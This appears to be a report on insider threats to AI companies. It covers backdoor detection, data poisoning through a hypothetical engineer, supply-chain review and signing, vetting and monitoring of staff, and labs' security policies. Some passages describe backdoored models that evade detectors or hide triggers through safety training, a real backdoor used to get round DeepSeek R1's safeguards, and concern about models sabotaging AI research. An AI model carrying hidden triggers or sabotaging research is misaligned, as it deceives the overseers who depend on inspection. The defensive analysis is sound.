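Two methods did best. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it needs a lot of computing power. Language models also accept so many possible inputs that Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods infeasible for today's largest ones. The programme barely covered models above seven billion parameters.

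Detectors that score well in tests may also miss tampered models whose triggers work less reliably. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly, but the triggers in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst results were close to random guessing. Twelve is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models the typical detector lost very little accuracy. But an insider can deliberately choose a less reliable trigger, because someone who can repeat a request many times doesn't need the trigger to work every time.

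Detectors can also raise false alarms, because models pick up accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like deliberate backdoors. Even when a detector finds a real backdoor, nobody can guarantee its complete removal. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety training. Some of that training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

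An AI company can check its own training data. TrojAI's teams mostly worked without the training data because the programme was meant to help organisations that get their models from others. But checking the data isn't reliable either. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

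The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely used models, but they could have missed one. Banerjee and Aarne count one real backdoor, from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could later exploit the backdoor to get around the model's safeguards.

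Inspection works much better when the inspector knows what to look for. TrojAI's evaluators built simple detectors that recognised an active backdoor from a model's internal activity with high accuracy, but building them required examples containing the trigger. A company that suspects an employee could look for such examples in the data that person changed, if it has kept a record of the changes. Without that record, it would have to search for an unknown trigger phrase. A company therefore has good reason to spend more on preventing and recording changes than on inspecting the finished model.

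### One change on its way to customers

Laura, a hypothetical engineer, wants to add 20,000 customer-service conversations to a model's fine-tuning data, along with a small change to the program that loads them. She has hidden 250 poisoned conversations among the 20,000.

She submits both from her laptop and signs them with a cryptographic key stored on a small physical device. The signature stops an outsider who has only her password from submitting changes in her name. It also makes it hard for her to deny later that she made the change, but it doesn't show that she made it in good faith.

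A second person then has to review it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common industry standard for this part of the process. At the highest level of its *Source* rules, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch, a version of the code that the company has put under these rules. If Laura submits the change herself, she counts as one of them. The approval applies only to the final version, so she can't get a harmless draft approved and then edit it. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a second reviewer could have caught a contractor who had access to the code and redirected funds to himself.

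Code review works less well for data. If Laura's reviewer reads 50 of the 20,000 conversations at random, the chance of opening at least one poisoned conversation is about 47%, and that conversation may look ordinary. A record of where each conversation came from helps more. If 19,750 came from the customer-support system and 250 from a file on Laura's laptop, the reviewer knows which ones to read. The import system has to write that record, because Laura would lie. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to log every later change to the data and, for AI-generated text, record which model produced it. Once the reviewer has approved the conversations, they should go into write-once storage, where nobody can swap them.

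Next, an automated system builds the reviewed code into the program that runs the training. SLSA's *Build* levels describe how far others can trust the record of where that program came from. At level 1 the record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2 the build system signs it, which deters employees who are afraid of being fired. At level 3 the build steps that Laura controls can't reach the signing key, so she can't forge the record without finding a serious flaw in the system. The training cluster can then refuse any program without a valid record. Researchers run experiments all day, so the company should apply this rule only to training whose results might reach customers.

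SLSA covers software, and a company has to extend the same idea to weights. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. When training ends, the company signs the hash of the finished model. The servers that run the model check their copy against it at startup and regularly afterwards, so nobody can substitute another version unnoticed. But if Laura's conversations got through review, the company will have signed a poisoned model, which will pass these checks.

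Hashes are less useful during training because the weights change at every step. For a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, saving a copy at every step would take an impractical 100,000 terabytes, while saving one every 1,000 steps would take 100 terabytes. Auditors also can't easily check the training by repeating it, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different weights even if nobody tampered with either.

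A team that doesn't report to Laura's manager should test the finished model. If she could read all the tests, she could train the model to pass them, so the testers should keep some of the tests secret. They should also store the model's hash with the results. Otherwise someone could submit a clean model for testing and release a different one.

The company then releases the model in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of customers, and keeps the previous version ready. Suppose customers get a billion answers a day and a fault spoils one in 10,000. The first stage would produce about 1,000 bad answers a day, enough for someone to notice. Laura's backdoor would produce none at this stage if only her accomplice knew the trigger. Going back to the previous version helps only if that version is clean, so the company needs to know which models learned from her conversations, including any trained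 on text that a poisoned model wrote.

The system prompt should go through the same review and hash check as the weights. A malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor that someone else planted.

All these steps produce logs, which are poor evidence if the people whose actions they record can edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to a team that the administrator can't influence. The log can't stop Laura from poisoning the data, but it makes the change much easier to trace to her.

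### Where the controls give way

Reviewers can't read all the code that AI now writes. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025 (Banerjee and Aarne). If an agent produces 6,000 lines a day, an engineer who can carefully read 300 lines an hour needs 20 hours to review them. An insider can hide a harmful line in a long change and later blame the AI for it.

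AI also makes it less clear whether a second person has reviewed a change. If Laura's agent submits a change and Laura approves it, the record shows two names but only one human was involved. SLSA requires two trusted people, so a colleague should have to approve it. The standard also lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted bot from this rule. That is reasonable for a simple program that copies code between repositories, but not for a coding agent, which follows its user's instructions. A second AI can look for flaws, but it shouldn't count as one of the two people, especially if Laura can change its instructions.

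Companies can focus careful review on the files that matter most, such as those that select training data, calculate rewards or record test results. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to see whether data filters catch them. A company could test its reviewers the same way by occasionally inserting a harmless but obvious flaw.

Every company also needs a way to act when a service fails at night and no reviewer is awake. An insider can wait for such an emergency or invent one. The unreviewed change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 came in the middle of the night. Restoring an earlier, approved version is enough in most emergencies, so the person on call can be allowed to do that alone. If they must make a new change, the system should alert several colleagues immediately and undo the change after a few hours unless someone else approves it. New training data is almost never that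 urgent, so it needs no emergency exception.

Senior staff are harder to restrain. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. Executives might also have more to gain, since a model secretly loyal to a chief executive could help that person influence customers or even governments. SLSA does not protect against an organisation that deliberately produces malicious software. If the chief executive orders a change and two obedient engineers approve it, every signature and hash will pass verification.

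The best technical safeguard is to prevent executives from changing these systems alone. Changing the review rules should require two people from different parts of the company. Someone outside management, such as a board member or an auditor, should receive a copy of the log and enough technical help to understand it. The company should also monitor junior researchers, because they handle the data and weights directly and their work attracts less attention than an executive's.

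These controls slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that companies won't adopt them widely unless the controls become easier to use. Reviewing every experiment would waste a lot of time because researchers discard most of what they try. A sensible compromise is to put few restrictions on early experiments and require the full set of checks before any data, code or weights from them go into a model that customers or other employees will use. The company then has to make sure that nobody secretly puts an unchecked file into one of those models.

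## How much vetting and monitoring of staff is justified?

Approval rules and egress limits apply to every employee, while vetting and monitoring are meant to find the few who are dangerous. *Vetting* means checking people before they get access, and sometimes again afterwards. *Monitoring* means recording what they do with that access and looking for signs of trouble. Honest employees lose some privacy to both, and anyone falsely suspected may lose their career.

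Background checks at most technology companies cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and research. For a US government security clearance, investigators also look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They take fingerprints and may use a polygraph, and lying to them can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues want a version of this for staff who handle model weights or other sensitive research, with several levels of vetting depending on what a person can access. Companies would repeat the check periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

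Some employers also give applicants personality questionnaires. Monitoring is more common. Nearly 80% of American employers use some electronic monitoring, according to *Electronic performance monitoring* (2024), a study of how staff react to it. Much of this monitoring measures how hard people work. Monitoring for insider risk tracks which files someone opens, where they copy them and which devices they plug in, and checks whether any of this is unusual for that person or their team.

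### What each measure might have caught

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, looked like an excellent hire on paper. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Washington Post* article. A deeper check might have found that he was a part-time partner in RAED Ventures, an investment firm that also lists a Saudi prince as a partner, and OpenAI could have asked him about that. But many honest engineers invest in their home region and hope to go back, as Alfozan said in a podcast that he did.

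| Measure | Whom it might have caught | Whom it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check in person | North Korean IT workers using stolen identities | Alfozan and Linwei Ding, who used their own names |
| Criminal-record and employment check | Nobody in the public AI cases, as far as is known | Alfozan, with his good record |
| Repeat check that asks about debts and outside work | Ding, who ran a company in China while Google employed him | Someone who takes a bribe the week after the check |
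| Government clearance | Ding, through his outside work and long stay in China | Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Chelsea Manning, who all had clearances |
| Personality screening | No known case | Anyone whom an outsider coerces or deceives |
| Monitoring of devices and files | Ding; Ali Alzabarah at Twitter | Someone who photographs a screen or describes a method over dinner |
| Checks of rooms and badge records | Ding, whose badge was in California while he was in China | Someone who works alone from home |

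The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. His case doesn't show that clearances are useless, because nobody knows how many would-be spies the process rejected or deterred. Personality screening is the hardest to justify. People who deliberately harm their employers tend to be more self-centred and deceitful, but an applicant who wants the job can hide these traits, and no questionnaire can predict a gambling debt or the arrest of a relative.

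Monitoring would have had more to detect, because most of these people did something unusual on a company system. Alzabarah, for example, allegedly looked up thousands of accounts that his job didn't require him to open. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which colleagues were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026) reports that cameras had also filmed him near the conference room several times before anyone found the recorder. The footage shows a pattern in hindsight, but at the time it would have looked like an engineer moving around the office as usual.

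Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risk, told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies usually verify someone's identity and then trust what that person does, so they can miss threats that develop later (Mint). Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence supports it, since most known insiders became threats after joining.

### Why most people flagged are innocent

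Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 5 of whom are compromised, and its monitoring system flags 90% of compromised employees and 1% of honest ones. These numbers are invented. The system would flag 4 or 5 compromised employees and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged employee would have only about a 1 in 12 chance of being compromised, even though the system is right about 99% of honest staff.

This happens because honest employees are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the compromised employees together. The result changes a good deal with the way the company uses the system:

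| How the company uses the system | Compromised people flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on all 5,000 staff | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The same, with false alarms cut to 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Only on 200 people who can reach the weights, 2 of them compromised | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |
| On all staff, then an equally accurate second check of those flagged | 4.1 | 0.5 | 89% |
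| On all staff every month for a year | 5 | 570 | 1% |

The third row assumes that outsiders concentrate on people with valuable access, which seems likely, but it leaves three compromised employees elsewhere unwatched. The fourth row works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. If the system flagged someone for logging in at midnight, a reviewer who looks at the same logins will add little. The last row assumes that each month's errors fall on people at random, but the same few night workers might be flagged every month, which would spare their colleagues but be miserable for them.

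No AI company is known to have published its detection and false-alarm rates, and nobody knows how many employees are compromised. If the example had only one compromised employee, the chance that a flagged person was compromised would fall to about 2%.

HR should treat a monitoring flag as a reason to start an inquiry, not as proof of wrongdoing. An analyst should first look for an innocent explanation, such as a new project or a deadline, without telling the person's manager. If the analyst finds none, someone can ask the employee. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article on how companies run insider-risk programmes, recommends that investigators look for evidence against their suspicion as well as for it. If model weights seem to be leaving the network, the company should stop the transfer at once, but it can do so without suspending anyone. When an inquiry finds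 nothing, the flag shouldn't affect the employee's pay or promotion, and the company should delete the details once any legal duty to keep them has passed.

The inquiry also has to be thorough, or a correct alert will lead nowhere, as Google's first one about Ding did.

### The case for strict vetting

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies now face much the same threats as defence contractors but vet their staff as ordinary technology firms do. They write that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. A commercial background check can't show whether an employee has debts that a briber could exploit or is in contact with a foreign intelligence service, but security clearance investigators look into both.

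Clearances would also let staff receive secret warnings from the government. Western intelligence officials told Twitter about Alzabarah, and an AI company may need a similar warning that includes details an uncleared security chief is not allowed to hear.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and didn't put them among the ten most important priorities. The paper's example of Ding, whom it describes as having stolen secrets for China's benefit, is also weaker than it looks, because a judge threw out his espionage convictions in August 2026. Three of the twelve authors work for the security company Irregular, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. The ones they list concern testing, audits and standards, so this is only a slight reason to discount the paper's advice on vetting.

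Some American officials want companies to scrutinize foreign nationals especially closely. Members of the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese citizens at AI companies a national security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing (Mint). In March 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China in a court dispute with the company, Infobae reports. Senator Jim Banks raises the same concern in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. He and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September that would require AI companies working with the Pentagon to explain how they vet staff and manage insider threats.

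This view doesn't depend on doubting anyone's character. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the state can pressure the relatives of even the most loyal employee. Governments can rarely pressure the family of an engineer from Ohio in this way, and an employer who ignores the difference overlooks a real risk.

### What suspicion of foreigners costs

American AI companies can't easily do without foreign researchers. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American, and that a significant number of OpenAI's employees weren't US citizens (Infobae). She wanted a faster route to citizenship for these workers. Her company needs them, but her critics don't dispute that there are many. After Alfozan's arrest, the investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey of the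 weapons maker Anduril renewed their calls for the industry to focus on hiring US citizens.

Citizenship is also a poor guide to who is compromised. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee whom Saudi Arabia paid, was an American citizen. No reliable estimate exists for AI companies, but suppose foreign nationals were five times as likely to be compromised as citizens, at 1 in 400 compared with 1 in 2,000. A rule excluding them would still turn away 399 harmless people for each compromised one.

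The China Initiative shows the risk of organizing investigations around a country. The US Justice Department began it in November 2018 to pursue the theft of American secrets for China, but it came to include academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT.

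The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found that real security concerns, not bias, lay behind the cases, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities that winter and found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These figures could be too high, because worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. They still suggest that a campaign against theft can drive away the people whose work it is meant to protect.

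An AI company could repeat this mistake with software. If 2,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals, a system that treats trips and calls abroad as suspicious might wrongly flag 40 of them (2%) and 10 of the other 3,000 employees (about 0.3%). The overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%, so the company wouldn't notice the disparity unless it counted the two groups separately.

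Foreign staff who expect suspicion may also stop reporting approaches from foreign governments. A researcher whose cousin has passed on a request from a Chinese official will hesitate to mention it to a security team that already regards Chinese nationals as a weakness. The official can then threaten to reveal the unreported contact. When the US government barred gay people from federal jobs, blackmailers could similarly threaten to expose gay employees.

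Gekker and colleagues accept that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Researchers often solve a problem by complaining about it to someone on another team, and they do this less when they are unsure who is allowed to hear about it or worry that an odd question will be recorded.

Vetting can, however, help foreign researchers keep their jobs. A presidential memorandum offers willing AI companies government help with personnel vetting, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that this would help foreign staff continue working on advanced models, some of whose outputs may be export-controlled. But non-citizens can't normally get a full US clearance, so a company that required one would have to move them off sensitive work. Gekker and colleagues also suggest a tailored investigation that borrows parts of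 the clearance process without granting a clearance, which a foreign researcher could pass. Particle News' *Anthropic rebuts Pentagon in new filings as DoD reasserts risk label* reports that when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's foreign staff, the company pointed to its existing cleared personnel.

American discrimination law bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Employers also may not prefer citizens to refugees or to most permanent residents, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that the company's export-control checks had made improper demands of permanent residents, such as asking them to show a foreign passport. People on temporary work visas have less protection. Alfozan was a permanent resident, so the rules that restrict sharing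 controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States wouldn't have applied to him.

The safest course, legally and practically, is to base the depth of a check on what the job gives access to, and to ask everyone in that job the same questions. "Could anyone put pressure on you or your family?" is also a fair question for an engineer from Ohio, who may have a violent ex-husband or gambling debts.

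### Do supportive employers have fewer insiders?

A company can also try to give people fewer reasons to turn against it. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), from Carnegie Mellon University's security research group CERT, contrasts controls that force people to behave with practices that make them want to, such as fair pay, flexible hours and managers who listen.

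They began with three insiders who had deliberately caused harm while disgruntled. Using public sources, they rated each from −2 to +2 for engagement with the job, connection with colleagues and *perceived organisational support*, meaning how far employees believe the organisation values their work and cares about them. Perceived support was low in all three cases. One insider had been fairly absorbed in the job, and two got on well with colleagues while betraying their employer.

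The researchers then surveyed members of a group of insider-threat professionals. They couldn't expect employees to admit theft in a questionnaire, so they asked one well-informed person at each organisation to judge whether employees there generally felt supported, using a standard 36-item questionnaire. The same person estimated how often employees committed various kinds of computer-related theft and sabotage. Twenty-three organisations gave usable answers.

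Organisations with more support had less misbehaviour. Each extra point on the five-point support scale was associated with a misbehaviour score 1.04 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). The association with how fairly the organisation treated people, measured separately, was weaker, at 0.35 points.

Moore and colleagues say they can't generalise from this sample or show that support caused the difference. Another weakness is that the same person judged both the company's support and its employees' misbehaviour. Someone who is proud of their employer may rate it highly on support and assume that few colleagues steal. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, if a company becomes stricter and colder after several thefts. The list of misbehaviour also included plagiarising a co-worker, which is very different from selling model weights.

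They also built a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees, roughly 150 of them disgruntled. They assumed that 0.2% of the disgruntled employees would attack each year, or about six attacks in twenty years. When they made employees 50% slower to become dissatisfied and 50% quicker to recover, incidents fell by half. This result illustrates their idea but doesn't test it, because they assumed from the start that attacks come from disgruntled employees.

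*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* goes further, calling the evidence from this and related research convincing enough to act on now. That conclusion is too strong for theft and espionage. But treating staff well has other benefits, such as keeping people who would otherwise leave, so a company risks little by trying it. It would help least against a planted employee or someone whose family is under threat. At an AI company that already pays very well, staff may resent having an idea stolen or a project cancelled, which a pay rise won't fix.

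### Does monitoring discourage people from coming forward?

Employees may report less to a company that monitors them closely. No study appears to have tested this for the reports that matter most here, such as an employee admitting a crime or disclosing a blackmail attempt. The closest evidence is about how people feel and behave when an employer monitors their work.

Wolff, Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people descriptions of workplaces with monitoring systems. People felt more anxious about being judged, and accepted the system less, when managers could see the data, according to *Article published* (2025), a summary by FAU, the researchers' German university. The workplaces were hypothetical, but the results suggest keeping security logs away from line managers. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Outcomes* (Sivarajan, 2025) reviews research on *psychological safety*, the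 belief that one can speak up at work without suffering for it, and concludes that constant monitoring undermines trust.

Monitoring can make dishonesty more likely. In an experiment with 200 American employees, researchers told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those told about the surveillance cheated more, according to the researchers' article *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, on Bob Morris's blog. The researchers think people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. Fair treatment reduced the effect (Advisory Board, 2022).

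Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. IT Business Edge quotes a study of restaurants in which theft fell after monitoring became stricter, mostly because existing staff behaved better rather than because managers fired the thieves. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* reports that the US Transportation Security Administration installed cameras after passengers made more than 7,000 complaints in 2009 about property that had vanished during airport screening. Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan found that screeners then tried to stay out of sight, which made managers watch them more closely. Neither case applies directly to an AI company, because a waiter who pockets cash is easier to deter than an engineer under threat.

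Monitoring could also increase self-reports. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people confess when they expect to be worse off staying silent, and good monitoring makes silence riskier. An engineer who knows the company logs every large transfer may admit to one before an analyst calls. This works only if employees trust the company's promise of leniency.

Explaining the monitoring to staff probably helps. HRD's *Is it worth it?* describes a Canadian report in which workers had better outcomes when the employer explained its surveillance clearly, aimed it at safety and kept it limited. An AI company could tell staff which actions it records, who sees the alerts and how many inquiries ended with no action. It can keep the exact alert thresholds secret, since publishing them would mainly help a thief. It should also count self-reports before and after any new monitoring begins, which would provide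 better evidence than anything published so far.

### Legal limits

American law leaves private employers a lot of freedom to monitor company devices, particularly when staff have agreed in writing. Its restrictions apply mostly to particular methods. A company that hires another firm to run a background check must get the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, with a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss. Disability law forbids employers to require medical examinations before offering someone a job, and a federal appeals court decided in 2005 that a personality test designed partly to diagnose mental illness counted as one.

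California, where most leading AI companies are headquartered, adds further limits. Employers there generally can't demand access to employees' personal social media accounts, except in some investigations. They need everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and employees of large companies can ask to see the personal data their employer holds on them. Throughout the United States, employers may not spy on staff who are discussing pay or organising a union, so a system that searches messages for signs of discontent could easily break the law.

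In the European Union, employers have to justify monitoring their staff. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a company needs a specific purpose and may collect only the data that purpose requires. An employee's consent seldom counts, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The law also restricts fully automated decisions, so a company can't let software dismiss or suspend someone on its own. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU country, held that Romania had failed to protect a man whose employer had read his private messages. The judges asked whether he had been warned, how far the monitoring went and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

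In Germany, employees' elected works council must agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company could not use a tool in Paris that looks for stress or resentment in employees' faces and voices. The Act also classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk.

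A company with offices on both continents can stay within most of these rules by matching its scrutiny to access. It can confirm everyone's identity in person and log what everyone does with sensitive files. It can also ask the few hundred people who can access the weights or change a finished model about debts, outside work and pressure from others, and repeat the questions every year or two. It has much less reason to read a recruiter's private messages, since that would invade her privacy and do little to protect the model.

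## What do AI companies and the law now provide against insiders?

Few laws specify how an AI company should protect its models from its own staff. Most commitments come from the companies, which can change them. These commitments seldom distinguish an employee who steals alone from one who works for a foreign government. Anthropic has publicly made that distinction and later revised it.

### How Anthropic's promise has changed

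By early 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included ASL-3, a security standard for models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic designed it to stop most thieves, including any among its own employees. The standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026).

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the exclusion. On weapons, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any subject, than through theft.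 It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. With models that could do AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the models themselves.

The argument about jailbreaks doesn't account for a thief who posts the weights online, where anyone can download them. It is also not much comfort that few employees could steal a model, since a recruiter needs only one of them. The argument is strongest for a government that steals a model and keeps it to itself, but that government could use the model for much besides weapons.

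The line is also hard to apply. In its May 2025 report on the new protections, Anthropic counted basic insiders and criminal gangs among the attackers it meant to stop, and listed coercing employees as a method of attack. The protections were therefore apparently meant to stop a gang that blackmailed an engineer, but not an intelligence service that did the same. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, was wrong about which government was getting his documents, and a security team watching a download would know even less about who would receive the files. People have also disagreed about whether staff at the data centres that hold Anthropic's models count as insiders under the policy, though Anthropic requires its partners to have their own insider-threat protections.

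In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
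| Replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of theft or sabotage; experimental security projects | Roughly level 4, plus controls that stop even the most privileged employees, up to the chief executive, from using a model to cause a catastrophe |

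The 2026 policy neither repeats the 2025 exclusion as a rule nor withdraws it. In the first two rows, Anthropic's plan still relies on ASL-3, which it did not design to stop sophisticated or state-backed insiders. Its recommendation in the last row would cover both, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain the risk, it will delay its most capable models until its protections match theirs.

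Anthropic thinks its models could reach the last row as soon as early 2027. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have the central logs working by 1 January 2027 and a broad hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027, so the models may arrive before the hardening is finished. The company calls these dates public goals, not hard commitments. It has already postponed one such goal, a mock research environment with extreme security, from May to September 2026. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much such security would slow its work, but hadn't given physical security the same attention.

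Anthropic has also stopped routinely running a check relevant to secret changes to a model. For a time, it examined a representative sample of its later training data and reward signals to see whether they fitted its published principles for the model. It stopped because the check found nothing that ordinary reviews had missed. That is reasonable if the ordinary reviews are good, but the result is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data, because someone planting a backdoor would try to make each example look normal.

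Anthropic says outside auditors examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it doesn't describe them. About once a year, another firm is due to check whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its protections work. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. It used to promise to show the complete versions to everyone with its regular internal clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised to show them only to at least 200 employees. The change reduces the number of people who could leak the complete reports, but also the number who could notice if the public version omits something important.

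### What the other companies claim

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous ability: level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND expects only companies at level 3 or above to withstand insiders. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could therefore meet the recommendation without protection designed to stop an employee.

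xAI's August 2025 framework aimed for security that would stop a motivated non-state attacker. That would include an engineer bribed by a rival company but not one recruited by a foreign government. Meta's February 2025 framework would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft. This reduces the number of possible insiders but makes it easier for a recruiter to identify whom to approach. OpenAI claims the broadest protection, against insiders, criminals and governments, but gives the fewest details about how capable an insider its security programme could stop.

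| Company | Insiders it claims to withstand | Insiders it excludes or leaves unclear | Staff working on insider risk | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Basic" insiders | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, under ASL-3 | No separate figure; 5.2% of all staff worked on security or related tasks in May 2025 | Audits of the early ASL-3 design; general security certificates |
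| OpenAI | Insiders in general | How capable or well-backed an insider it means | A dedicated team of undisclosed size | Outside firms test its systems; no known published result on insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model; level 3 and above should cover insiders | Insiders in general at level 2; state-directed ones at level 3 | No known public figure | No known published check on insiders |
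| Meta | None named; a small team for high-risk models | How it would stop a member of that team | No known public figure | No known published check on insiders |
| xAI | By implication, those not working for a state | By implication, those working for a state | No known public figure | No known published check on insiders |

The documents date from different years, and a vague promise can look better in a table than a precise one like Anthropic's, which states what it excludes. It would be fairer to compare the companies by hiring people to play dishonest employees at each one and publishing how far they got. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to simulate insider attacks, but no company is known to have published results from such a test.

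### OpenAI's insider-risk team

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of the team that guards its secrets against insiders, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which cites the technology news site The Information. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar doesn't say how many people left or whether anyone replaced them, so the company may have weakened the team or may have wanted different skills.

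In early 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* with at least five years' experience. The engineer would write and tune rules that detect suspicious behaviour, automate investigations from the first alert to the end, and supply evidence to HR, the legal department and other investigators. The threats include misuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new risks in AI infrastructure.

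OpenAI has since announced other security work. Its *The defender's window is closing* describes a "sprint" in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to find and fix weaknesses across its systems. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI said it was planning another sprint with researchers from Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had recently claimed to have reached Anthropic's internal Slack channels. OpenAI announced this after Reuters asked about complaints from OpenAI employees, according to the Reuters report that NDTV carried. The company also raised its bug bounties, the rewards for reporting security flaws. An exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

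This work would help against some insiders, because a flaw that lets an ordinary account open restricted code is as useful to a bribed engineer as to a hacker. It does little to stop an employee who misuses permissions the company meant to give.

### Which rules can anyone enforce?

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them, and the buildings and machines they run on, with adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet that duty. Companies that sign must state which attackers they intend to withstand, and insiders have to be among them. The code's section on insider threats has four items:

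- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased model weights, could reasonably get that access, or can reach the systems that control it
- training for staff in how to recognise and report insider threats
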